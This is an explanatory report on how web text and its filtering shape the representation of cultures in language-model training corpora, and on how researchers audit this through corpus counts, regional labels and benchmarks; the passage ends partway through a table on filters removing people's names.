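# Cultural stereotyping and omission in web text, and how they are audited through language models

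## The text, the models and the cultures being audited

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting how a text continues. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of text, most of it web pages. The web covers some cultures often and in detail, but others mainly through one or two overused themes or hardly at all. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies such programs, have spent several years trying to measure how much of this unevenness carries over into what models write. They call this work auditing. An audit compares a model, or the text it learned from, with some standard of how cultures might reasonably appear.

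### From web page to model

The text starts as a crawl, in which software follows links from page to page and saves copies. Many developers take theirs from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes regular snapshots of the web. The July 2025 snapshot holds 2.4 billion documents and about nine terabytes of text, according to *API Endpoint*, the manual for infini-gram mini, a tool for searching the snapshot. Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or copies of other pages, so developers filter it. They remove duplicates, choose which languages to keep and drop pages that score badly on an automatic quality test. The remaining text, usually with some books, code and scientific papers added, is the pretraining corpus.

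During pretraining, the model processes this corpus as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training, called post-training, enables it to hold a conversation, reason at length or decline a request. *Olmo 3*, a 2025 announcement from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists both kinds of model, Olmo 3-Base and the Think and Instruct versions that the institute built on it.

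The first stage uses far more text than the others. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published in November 2026, gives figures for a family of small base models. The largest was trained on 5.07 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of curated text and another 100 billion to adapt it to long documents. The first stage therefore supplied about 96 percent of that base model's training text.

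Why should repetition in the text matter? The simplest possible language model, a table of counts, makes the reason visible. infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the manual of a related search tool, estimates the chance that "processing" follows "natural language" like this:

$$P(\text{processing} \mid \text{natural language}) = \frac{\text{Cnt}(\text{natural language processing})}{\text{Cnt}(\text{natural language})}$$

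Suppose a corpus contains the words "Scots are" 1,000 times, and "thrifty" comes next in 100 of those cases. The table gives "thrifty" a probability of 10 percent. If a hundred more websites copy the same joke about thrifty Scots, the probability rises to 200 out of 1,100, or 18 percent, though nothing about Scots has changed. A neural network generalises across wordings instead of storing such a table, so a story about a tight-fisted Glaswegian can also raise the probability of "thrifty". But pretraining still rewards the network for matching the frequencies in the text, without separately testing whether a statement is true or fair.

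Infini-gram also shows what happens to a culture that the text leaves out. When the corpus lacks the full phrase in a query, the tool can fall back on the longest ending of the phrase that does occur. If a people's name never comes before "are", it drops the name and predicts from whatever follows "are" in general. Neural models do something looser, but when their training text contains little about a group, they arguably also fill in from text about everyone else.

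### Standing in for a culture

An auditor has to decide what a culture is before counting anything, and the field has mostly avoided the question. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found none that explicitly defined the word. The papers instead defined it implicitly through their choice of dataset. A paper that tests a model on festivals in India, for example, in effect uses festivals and India as cultural proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for something that can't be counted directly.

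That example combines a demographic proxy, which picks out a group of people (a country, a religion, an age group), with a semantic one, which picks out a domain of life such as food, kinship or etiquette. The 90 papers cluster on the demographic axis, where 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, propose a taxonomy based on content instead, with an ideational branch (concepts, knowledge, values, norms, artworks), a linguistic one (dialects and styles) and a social one (relationships, settings, the purposes of talk). Across 127 publications, they too found that most work relies on standard languages or national borders, which leaves the linguistic and social branches understudied. This gap matters for audits because a model could name Ghanaian dishes correctly and still get wrong how a nephew in Ghana speaks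 to his uncle.

Nationality is the most convenient proxy for culture when questioning a model, because it fits into a prompt ("My neighbor is Ghanaian") and population figures are available for comparison. But using it misses variation within a country. Liu and colleagues give the example of tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north, so a question about "the Chinese version" has no single right answer. It also misses peoples who live across several countries, such as the Kurds, and social divisions such as caste. Adilazuarda and colleagues suspect that caste gets so little attention because researchers take their demographic categories from Western debates about diversity.

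Language is a practical way to sort a corpus by culture, because software can label the language of billions of pages with little computation. But many cultures can share one language. A coffee with extra sugar and milk is a "Kopi Ga Dai" in Singaporean English and a "double-double" in Canada, yet pages using either term are labelled English, as is a Nigerian's English-language essay on Yoruba cooking. Labelling pages by locale, which pairs a language with a region (such as Arabic in Egypt), recovers some of these distinctions.

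Regions are even coarser units than countries. Grouping countries gives each group more data and steadier statistics, but it lumps together countries as different as Morocco and Mozambique under "Africa". The usual comparison group, a single "West", has the same defect. Adilazuarda and colleagues call this contrast sociologically problematic, since the West contains as many cultural groups as anywhere else, but they accept that it is useful in practice for showing that a model covers other places poorly.

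The case for using cities to represent cultures is mainly practical. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) points out that countries record ethnicity in different ways or not at all, whereas a list of cities means the same thing everywhere. It adds that cities already stand for whole communities in news, finance and tourism. But using cities leaves out the countryside, where many people live very differently from those in the capital.

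None of these proxies shows who wrote the text. Anthropologists distinguish thin description, an outsider's account of what a group does, from thick description, which includes the group's own reasons for doing it. A count of pages that mention Ghana does not show which kind of description they contain, or whether Ghanaians wrote any of them.

### Omission, simplification and stereotype

Omission means that a culture is missing, or nearly missing, from a place where it could have appeared. For example, a user might ask a model a hundred times for ten countries with interesting wedding customs and never get a Central Asian country. One such list would prove little, because any list of ten leaves out most countries. The evidence is the pattern across many lists, judged against a reference share such as the region's share of world population.

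In simplification, the culture appears, but only through one or a few themes. A model simplifies Jamaica if it writes fifty passages about the country, each on a different subject, and steers them all to beaches and reggae. Fact-checking can miss this because every sentence may be true.

A stereotype is a generalised trait attached to the members of a group. If the Korean pupil in a model's school stories is always the one who excels at mathematics, that is a stereotype, even though the trait is flattering. However often the Jamaican passages mention beaches, they do not stereotype Jamaicans in this sense unless they also attribute a trait to them.

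Qadri and colleagues, who tested a model's descriptions of cities and its travel recommendations, took the first two ideas from media studies, where they originated in work on American television. In *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media* (1978), the sociologist Tuchman borrowed the phrase "symbolic annihilation" from the communication researcher George Gerbner and named three forms of it: condemnation, trivialisation and absence. The evidence for absence was that men made up 68 percent of the characters in prime-time drama in 1952 and 74 percent in 1973. For trivialisation, Tuchman pointed to a soap opera in which male physicians performed the operations while female physicians mostly fetched case histories.

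Two features of that argument carry over to models. First, Tuchman measured absence against two reference shares, and the choice between them changes the size of the finding. Women were 26 percent of the 1973 characters, which was 25 points below their share of the population (51 percent) and roughly 15 points below their share of the labour force (well over 40 percent). Second, Tuchman asked where the skew came from. If the need to please advertisers explained it, public television should have done better, but a study by Muriel Cantor found much the same message about women there. Tuchman concluded that commerce was not solely responsible. Auditors of models face a similar problem in separating the effects of the web, the filters and the later training.

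The borrowing is not exact. Qadri and colleagues use "caricature" for the shallow portrayals they count as erasure, and neither of their two terms corresponds to condemnation. This report classes hostile text about a group as stereotype. The original verdict was also bold. In *Gender*, a later overview of the field, Gill remarks on the "extraordinary confidence" of such early analyses. Counting characters on a screen shows who appeared, but separate evidence is needed to show how viewers interpreted what they saw.

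Skewed output may harm people who use models and many who never do. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite work in which conversational systems without cultural awareness alienated users, who came to mistrust the systems and then stopped using them. Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, add offensive replies and the flattening of cultural identities. Non-users can be harmed through what others read about them: a pupil whose homework helper offers only one theme about Somalia learns that theme, and a town that no travel assistant recommends loses visitors. Qadri and colleagues fear a loop in which models scale up the misrepresentation already present in older media, further harming cultures that were poorly represented to begin with. Most of these harms are inferred from plausible mechanisms, and Adilazuarda and colleagues list the lack of studies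 of effects in real applications as a major gap.

### Reading the corpus or questioning the model

An auditor can search the text directly if the corpus is searchable. The search tool infini-gram answers most queries in tens of milliseconds, and can count how often "Ghanaian" occurs or how often it appears within 100 tokens of "jollof". Because it matches strings, a search for "Ghanaian" misses a page about a family "from Accra". The tool also estimates some large joint counts from a sample of documents. An auditor cannot tell from a count whether a passage praises or mocks, so somebody still has to read examples.

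The other route is to question the model. Nearly all the studies surveyed by Adilazuarda and colleagues treat it as a black box, varying the prompt and comparing the answers. Some make the model choose among prepared options, and others let it write freely. They usually use culture-conditioned prompts, which name a culture, and often add a culture-agnostic version, which names none, to show what the model assumes by default. Adilazuarda and colleagues found no study of culture that examined a model's internal states, and they doubt that the usual prompting methods are robust. This route works on any model that a person can query. Its weakness as evidence about the corpus is that filtering, pretraining, post-training and the wording of the prompt also affect the answer.

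When a model's training corpus is public, auditors can study the text and the model's output together. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that links a model's output back to its training text, which is known as attribution. The tool needs access to that text, which most developers do not provide. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of AI companies, ranks training data among the subjects on which they disclose least.

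As of December 2026, the models fall into three groups. Outsiders have neither the weights nor the training corpus of the most capable commercial models. Developers of open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, let anyone download the finished model but don't release the training text. The third group is small and fully open, and includes the Olmo models, Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus. The Swiss AI Initiative's project page, *Apertus*, describes a model trained on more than 1,000 languages, with documented training data, code and weights. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry lists the base model's training data as released and its use as documented. That corpus, Dolma 3, has 5.9 trillion tokens, and Ai2 (2025) released all of it. An earlier version, *Dolma* (2024), had three trillion.

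People can download a public corpus and still have no way to search it. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an account of how infini-gram came about, points out that a dataset of a dozen terabytes is too large for the search function of the site that hosts it. Someone has to build an index first, and the public indexes lag behind the newest corpora.

| Corpus | Size | Public index |
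| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | 5.9 trillion tokens | not on infini-gram's list |
| OLMo 2 pretraining mix | 4.6 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| DCLM-baseline | 4.3 trillion tokens | infini-gram and infini-gram mini |
| Dolma 1.7 | 2.6 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| RedPajama | 1.4 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| The Pile | 0.38 trillion tokens | infini-gram and infini-gram mini |
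| C4 | 0.2 trillion tokens | infini-gram |
| Common Crawl, January to July 2025 | 2.4 to 3.0 billion documents per snapshot | infini-gram mini |

Researchers use these corpora as a stand-in for the training data of closed models, assuming that developers who start from much the same web end up with broadly similar text. This is reasonable for the crawl but less so for the filtering, which each company does in its own way. Auditors who want to read a corpus and also query the model trained on it have to use models that trail the leading ones. Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reports that one of these, Apertus, was downloaded four million times in its first year but still cannot compete because of weaknesses on key tasks.

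## Counting the places and languages in web text

An auditor who suspects that a corpus omits a culture needs two numbers: the culture's share of the text, and the share one might have expected. Dividing one by the other gives the representation ratio:

$$\text{representation ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the text}}{\text{reference share}}$$

At a ratio of 1, the culture fills as much of the text as expected, at 0.1 a tenth as much, and at 0 it is missing. Because the measure is relative, adding a billion English pages to a corpus lowers the ratio for Tamil and every other language, even though the amount of text in those languages hasn't changed.

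Most of these counts are of languages. *The method behind the unprecedented production of indicators* (Pimienta, Blanco and Müller de Oliveira, 2023) uses two ratios for the 329 languages with more than a million native speakers. "Virtual presence" is a language's share of web content divided by its share of the world's speakers. "Content productivity" is the same share of content divided by the language's share of the world's speakers who have an internet connection.

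The choice of reference share can change whether a language appears overrepresented or underrepresented. For example, an invented language might account for 0.9 percent of the pages in a corpus and have 80 million native speakers, 36 million of them online, plus 120 million second-language speakers. The example assumes a world of 8 billion people, 6 billion of them online. Because many people speak more than one language, the speaker counts for all languages add up to more than the world's population. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from the observatory of internet languages where Pimienta works, puts the total at 1.44 times the number of native speakers, or 11.5 billion in this example.

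| Reference share | Calculation | Expected share | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World population | 80 million of 8 billion | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| Internet users | 36 million of 6 billion | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| Speakers, native and second-language | 200 million of 11.5 billion | 1.7% | 0.5 |

The same set of pages can make a language look roughly proportionate, over-represented by half, or half missing, depending on the baseline. World population is the natural baseline for checking whether people's lives reach the text at all. Internet users are a better one for checking whether people who could publish do so. But poor internet access is one of the main reasons a culture is missing from the web, and dividing by internet users hides that.

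Pimienta and colleagues report that content productivity rarely falls below 0.5 or rises above 1.5 for languages with a full digital existence. They suspect an economic law under which publishers supply content wherever there are connected readers. They use this pattern to estimate each language's content from its connected speakers, adjusting for factors such as internet traffic and software support. Because they estimate content shares this way rather than by counting pages, a productivity ratio near 1 is partly a result of the method. They put the margin of error at plus or minus 20 percent but did not calculate it statistically.

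### How much of the web is English?

Estimates of English's share of the web depend heavily on what one counts. *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, from the web technology survey company W3Techs, puts English at 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026. W3Techs runs a language detector on the home page of each popular site and records one language per site, so a hotel chain with an English home page and editions in nine other languages counts as English. Pimienta and colleagues argue that this method greatly overstates the presence of English.

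OBDILCI estimates each language's share of web pages. Its April 2026 figures for the whole web are 20.1 percent English, 19.0 percent Chinese, 7.7 percent Spanish and 3.8 percent Hindi. For the million most visited sites, English hardly changes (21.8 percent), but Chinese drops to 2.8 percent and Hindi to 0.75 percent. OBDILCI attributes the drops to rankings that favour European languages. An auditor who samples popular sites would therefore find a much smaller share of Hindi than one who could sample the whole web.

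Language models learn from crawls, however, and a crawl is a sample with its own biases. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to April 2024. About 40 percent of the documents were classified as English and had already gone into FineWeb, an English corpus. The team built FineWeb2, which has about 5 billion documents, from the rest. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two corpora together have 30.9 billion documents, so by subtraction English makes up about 84 percent of the total.

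| What is counted | English share |
| --- | --- |
| Pages on the whole web, April 2026 (OBDILCI's estimate) | 20% |
| Documents in 96 Common Crawl snapshots (Penedo and colleagues) | about 40% |
| Popular websites, August 2026 (W3Techs) | 49.5% |
| Documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2 combined | about 84% |

Part of the jump to 84 percent comes from how duplicates were removed. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicate pages from FineWeb2 across all snapshots, whereas duplicates in FineWeb were removed only within each snapshot. An English page that Common Crawl saved twenty times can therefore count twenty times in FineWeb, while a Turkish page saved as often can count only once in FineWeb2. The next section covers the effects of filtering.

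For smaller languages, Common Crawl publishes the share of web pages whose main language is each of the 160 that its detector recognises. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, copies these shares for a 2026 crawl, CC-MAIN-2026-34. Gujarati has 0.0127 percent of pages and Amharic 0.0046 percent, and 122 language codes fall below 0.1 percent. (The headline number of speakers is much shakier, since the report found sources for only seven of the 122.)

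Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers, or 0.8 percent of humanity, which gives a ratio of roughly 0.016. The choice of reference share makes little difference to the conclusion that Gujarati is underrepresented. Even if only one Gujarati speaker in ten were online, the ratio would still be about 0.12. But it covers only text in Gujarati and leaves out whatever people in Gujarat write in English or Hindi.

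FineWeb2 includes many languages for which it has little text about the speakers' culture. The corpus covers 1,868 language-script pairs, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. In 70 percent of the pairs, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model can learn much of a language's grammar from a Bible translation, but almost nothing about how its speakers marry, cook or argue.

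The language labels are also unreliable for rare languages, where they matter most. If a detector mistakes one English page in 10,000 for a rare language, it will mislabel 100,000 pages out of a billion. If the crawl contains only 20,000 real pages in that language, five out of six pages with its label are wrong. Penedo and colleagues found corpora like this, sometimes with more than 90 percent of pages mislabeled, and used lists of distinctive words to clean them.

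In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight language detectors on web text in 109 languages, labelled line by line with the help of more than eighty volunteers. No detector did well on every kind of text, and the usual clean test sets overestimated accuracy on web pages for many languages. While preparing the data, the team used a fast detector to remove stray English lines, but they had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Shona and three other languages because it misclassified too many of their lines as English. When this happens, Nigerian Pidgin text stays in the corpus but is counted as English.

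Many detectors learn their rarer languages from religious text, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that GlotLID, the detector behind FineWeb2, tends to pick out religious pages. The large share of Bible text found in rarer languages may therefore partly reflect what the detector can recognise. The benchmark has a related weakness because annotators saw only pages that existing detectors had already flagged. Languages such as Shona are too rare on the web to find by reading random pages. Annotators also disagreed on some labels, and well over half of the lines with two different labels were marked as two kinds of Arabic, such as Egyptian and Modern Standard.

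### Searching for names

Researchers search for words to find how often English text mentions Ghana, since a count of languages doesn't measure this. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's in My Big Data?*, built a platform for ten mostly English corpora, including C4, The Pile and RedPajama. One part of the platform counts things such as web domains and duplicates across a whole corpus. The other is a search index that, like the index of a book, lists where each word appears, in this case by document.

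Searches of web text usually report document frequency, the number of documents that mention a word or phrase. Infini-gram can count every occurrence instead. Document frequency is the better guide to how widely a culture appears, because a genealogy page that repeats "Armenian" two hundred times adds only one to it but two hundred to a count of occurrences.

Neither number corrects for copying. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of RedPajama's documents are duplicates, and that a stock blog footer telling readers they can follow responses to an entry occurs more than 750,000 times in C4. A travel agency that lists forty countries at the bottom of every page would raise the counts of all forty without describing any of them.

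Ambiguous country names are a bigger problem. "Georgia" is also an American state, "Jordan" a basketball player, and "Chad" a first name. The size of the error also varies by country. Nearly every hit for "Azerbaijan" is about the country, while many for "Georgia" are about the state, so raw counts make Georgia look much better covered than it is.

An auditor can estimate how many search results refer to the right place by reading a random sample. Suppose a search for "Georgia" returns a million documents, and 30 of the 200 sampled are about the country. The best estimate is then 15 percent, or 150,000 documents, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 50,000 either way. Requiring a second word such as "Tbilisi" would exclude most pages about the US state, but it would also exclude pages about Georgian villages, so the remaining pages would overrepresent politics and city breaks.

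Searches also miss relevant pages. A search for "Myanmar" misses pages that only use "Burma", and a search for "Ivory Coast" misses pages that only use "Côte d'Ivoire". A harder problem is that people seldom name their own nationality when they write for each other. A Ghanaian cook writing for other Ghanaians has little reason to call jollof "Ghanaian food", but a foreign travel writer probably will. A search for the nationality therefore finds outsiders' accounts more easily than insiders', and an auditor can't correct for this by sampling the results, because they don't include the missing pages.

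### From web address to cultural category

FineWeb-CLaR is an attempt to go beyond language labels and names. Al Ghussin and colleagues went through all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2, assigned a region to as many as they could, and sorted samples from each locale by cultural category.

They inferred the region from the web address alone, using a table of 1.3 million domains, hosts and site sections that they had built from a sample of Common Crawl records from 2008 to 2026. Each record counted as a vote for a region, worth three points when the address's country ending, the language declared in the page's code and the language sent by the server all agreed, and one point when a country-specific server setting contradicted the ending. A high-confidence entry needed at least 20 points, 90 percent of the votes and support from three snapshots.

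For each document, the software then tries a series of clues in a fixed order and stops at the first that works. It looks for an explicit setting in the address, such as "gl=US", then for an entry in the table (pwc.com/uk, for instance), then for a marker such as "/jp/", and finally for a country ending such as .fr. It ignores endings like .tv and .ai because companies with no link to Tuvalu or Anguilla buy them.

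This produced a region for 25.61 percent of documents, or 7.9 billion. A low figure was likely, since Common Crawl reports that 55 percent of addresses in a 2025 crawl had generic endings such as .com. English documents received a region less often. An earlier run on all of FineWeb2 plus a small sample of English found a region for 55 percent of documents. The full run added 25.4 billion English documents, and only 19 percent of them received one. An English-language essay about Yoruba cooking on a .com blog, for example, would most likely receive none.

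No master list of correct regions exists, so Al Ghussin and colleagues checked samples of labelled pages against two imperfect signals, the server's location and the locale that the page declares for itself. High-confidence labels matched the declared locale in 41 percent of cases and low-confidence ones in about 10 percent. Agreement with the server's location was around 20 percent in both groups. The researchers treat many of the mismatches as pages whose region is ambiguous, which is fair for a page such as an Egyptian recipe on a French server. However, the labels are not a reliable guide to where a writer lives, and the researchers warn against using them that way.

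To study the documents' content, the team next sampled up to 10,000 from each of the 5,954 locales with at least 500 usable documents. The model BGE-M3 turned each document into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for documents on similar subjects. A second program then grouped each locale's documents into as many as 200 topics, and the team merged near-duplicates. Grouping each locale separately kept American and British subjects from determining the topics for other locales. This produced 801,344 topics, such as "Restaurant Dining" for American English and "Sports Media" for Egyptian Arabic.

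Finally, the team projected the topics onto 14 cultural categories, which they took from the taxonomy by Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen described earlier. These include artifacts, dialects, and norms and morals. BGE-M3 also turned a description of each category into numbers, and the weight of category $c$ in topic $t$ depends on how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

$$p(c \mid t) = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(e_t, e_c)/0.05\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(\cos(e_t, e_{c'})/0.05\right)}$$

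Here $e_t$ is the average of the topic's documents and $e_c$ is the category's description. The weights for each topic add up to 1. An even split over 14 categories would give each about 0.07, and the best-fitting category averaged only 0.124, so a typical topic counts a little towards every category. The team had planned to have a language model recheck only the doubtful topics, but 99.97 percent of topics qualified as doubtful. The model changed the main category for 7 percent of them.

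People found the task hard as well. Two annotators each sorted 100 topics into categories, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled on a common answer for 85 topics, which was the only human standard available, and the final automatic labels matched it for 22 percent of them. That is better than random guessing among 14 categories, but it gives very little support to a claim that Moroccan web text is short on, say, "norms and morals".

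Comparisons of whole profiles are somewhat more reliable. Al Ghussin and colleagues averaged the category weights for each locale and measured the distance between locales that share a language, on a scale from 0 (identical profiles) to 1 (no overlap). Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic were 0.079 apart, and Indian and American English 0.071. When the team randomly split a single locale's documents in half, the halves were almost always within 0.002 of each other. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the regional differences, which is good evidence that sorting a corpus only by language hides them.

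Differences between countries in web text may reflect differences between websites rather than culture. In 34 percent of locales, more than half of the documents come from a single web domain, and 83 locales depend entirely on one, typically a multilingual portal or a machine-translated content farm. If the documents from such a locale were split in half, the two halves would look alike because the same site dominates both.

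### Which cultures have text, and which have tests

Combining the 14 categories with 19 world regions gives 266 cells, such as dialects in Central Asia. Al Ghussin and colleagues count a cell as covered if at least 50 documents support it, and all 266 pass. But the number of documents varies more than a hundredfold between regions. Counting only English documents, Oceania has 719 million and Middle Africa, the UN's name for the area from Chad to Angola, has 20.5 million. Oceania has roughly 45 million people and Middle Africa 200 million, so there are about 16 documents per person for Oceania and one for every ten people for Middle Africa.

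The team also reviewed 277 cultural benchmarks, which are datasets for testing what models know about cultures or how they treat them. Two authors coded each benchmark by category, language and region. Fifty-six cells, or 21 percent, have text but no benchmark. The Caribbean lacks one in 11 of the 14 categories, Central America in 10 and Central Asia in 7. Benchmark makers tend to test knowledge and concepts, and more often neglect social matters such as what people are trying to achieve in a conversation.

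More gaps appear when the units are locales instead of world regions:

| Evidence for a category in a locale | Share of cells |
| --- | --- |
| Text and a benchmark | 26.5% |
| Text only | 63.9% |
| Benchmark only | 1.9% |
| Neither | 7.7% |

Tests are missing for large, wealthy places as well as small or poor ones. British English is the largest locale, with 1.33 billion documents, but has no benchmark in 8 of the 14 categories. Bosnian in Bosnia has 3 million documents and no benchmark specific to the region. These figures probably understate how much is untested, because a cell counts as tested if even one benchmark covers it, however few or poor its questions.

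### What can fifty documents show?

All 266 cells contain text, but the method almost guaranteed this result. Each topic spreads its weight over all the categories, so a region with only 700 documents would have about 50 in every cell even if its text were entirely about football, and every region has millions of documents. Al Ghussin and colleagues checked the result by replacing most of the category labels at random 1,000 times, and all 266 cells stayed covered each time. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that the result gives almost no information about the categories, since scrambling them doesn't change it.

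A coverage map can depend heavily on how the corpus was assembled. An earlier version of the analysis found that the Caribbean lacked both text and benchmarks in every category, but it used all of FineWeb2 and only about a fiftieth of the English text. With the full English corpus, Caribbean documents in English rose from 1.4 million to 66.5 million and the gap in text disappeared. Downsampling may not fully explain the apparent gap, because even the earlier version had millions of Caribbean documents, far more than the current 50-document rule requires.

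The new coverage may also be misleading. Most people in the Caribbean live in Cuba, Haiti and the Dominican Republic, where the main languages are Spanish and Haitian Creole. Yet the region's main languages other than English supply only 3.6 million documents, about 5 percent of its total. English-speaking islands, hotels and offshore companies could account for much of the rest. Although the region as a whole passes the test easily, coverage of Haitian life may be no better than before.

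Locales, at least, can fall below the threshold, but mostly because they have few documents. Chichewa in Malawi has 546 documents and fails in all 14 categories. An even split would put 39 in each, so it would fail whatever the documents were about. The share of cells with neither text nor a benchmark also depends on the counting rule, rising from 7.7 to 37.6 percent if each topic counts only towards its best category.

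A fixed threshold also lacks a reference share, so it doesn't account for population. Fifty documents might be plenty for an island of 5,000 people but would be almost nothing for a country of 50 million. More than ten million people speak Chichewa in Malawi, so the locale's 546 documents amount to fewer than one for every 18,000 speakers. Some Chichewa text is surely on .com addresses that the method could not place, but the locale would need thousands of times more documents to approach one per speaker.

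## What crawling and filtering remove

The corpora counted above are what remained after developers discarded most of the web text. One example is C4, an English corpus made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that 365 million of the snapshot's 1.1 billion English documents reached C4. Filtering removed about 89 percent of the tokens. The rules dropped placeholder text, pages with fewer than five sentences and lines without closing punctuation, so most of what they removed was probably no loss. But a culture's share of the corpus shrinks whenever its pages are removed at a higher rate than other pages, even if no rule mentions culture.

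### Text that crawlers never collect

Crawlers can only save what people have put online. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an active minority of users, disproportionately Western, educated and rich, writes most web content. C4 shows a similar imbalance even within English. Dodge and colleagues located the servers for 175,000 of its pages. For every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, India hosted 340, the Philippines 10, Pakistan 6 and Nigeria 3, though each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. The gap in where pages are written is smaller than the gap in hosting, because a Nigerian newspaper, for example, can rent a server in the United States.

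Website owners can also ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may fetch each part of the site, but compliance is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files from the million most visited websites. Of these sites, 9.5 percent disallowed Common Crawl's crawler and 10.6 percent disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot. Among the thousand most popular, a quarter disallowed GPTBot.

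Among news outlets that a media-rating site scored high for factual reporting, 55 percent blocked GPTBot, compared with 4 percent of those scored low. By political leaning, 58 percent of neutral outlets blocked it, compared with 20 percent of left-leaning and 4 percent of right-leaning ones. FineWeb became more partisan over roughly the same period. Domains whose links circulated mainly among Democrats or mainly among Republicans supplied 27.7 percent of its tokens in 2020 and 31.0 percent in 2025, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the change. They also found that in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rates as educational, more than 20 percent of the tokens from before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl from those pages. Even so, the share of FineWeb that qualifies as educational has risen slightly.

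This is evidence of a political skew, not a cultural one, because the study has no breakdown by country or culture and its measure of partisanship comes from American voters. Kenya's newspapers may block crawlers more often than its content farms do, but nobody can tell from these figures. Le Monde, the Washington Post and several other papers admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals while blocking others, so the public crawl and OpenAI's own collection are probably becoming less alike. This matters for auditors who use public crawls as a stand-in for closed training data.

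### Language filters and English from elsewhere

Developers of an English corpus usually keep a page only if a language detector gives it a high enough probability of being English, which for C4 was 99 percent. To find out whose pages fail such tests, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages on which website owners introduce themselves. If someone writes "I'm a potter in Nairobi", software can extract both the role and the place. The team gathered 10.3 million websites with such pages from Common Crawl snapshots of 2020 to 2023. They labelled 63 percent of the sites with the country the owner mentioned most often, and estimate that 91 percent of these labels are right. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site.

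One language detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from an Eastern Asian site as one from a Northern European site. Lucy and colleagues found that one cause was detectors mistaking English for another language because it contained the names of local people, places or products. The other was that some pages were multilingual, such as a shop's page with the same text in English and Chinese, and the filter judged each page as a whole. Asia still had the lowest scores on all four detectors after the team accounted for topic and page length. These figures probably understate the loss, since every page in the study had already passed a looser English test.

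### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

A blocklist removes any page that contains a forbidden word. C4's list, originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words, removed about 30 million documents. That was 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens, because removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and surviving ones about 430. Longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word, so the filter is more likely to remove a memoir than an advertisement.

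Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual, while others concerned medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a sample the team read, 36 percent of the removed documents mentioning "gay" and 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

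They also estimated each document's dialect, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and American census data:

| Most likely dialect | Documents removed by the blocklist |
| --- | --- |
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

A model trained on tweets can only roughly identify the dialect of a web page, but a sevenfold difference is hard to dismiss. The blocklist explains only a small part of the shortage of African American English, which made up 0.07 percent of documents in the finished corpus. Based on the removal rate, it would have made up about 0.11 percent without the blocklist.

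Toxicity classifiers score a whole passage instead of looking for single words. They learn from examples, often online comments, that people have labelled as abusive. If many of the abusive examples mention a particular group, the classifier can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse. *Towards Safer Pretraining* proposes separating pages that discuss a harmful subject from pages with toxic intent, which would help keep pages such as a history of lynching.

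In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on English samples from a 2024 crawl to see whose names the filters removed. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of people whom software could match to Wikidata, a public database of facts. They grouped these people by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group covered people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

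| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
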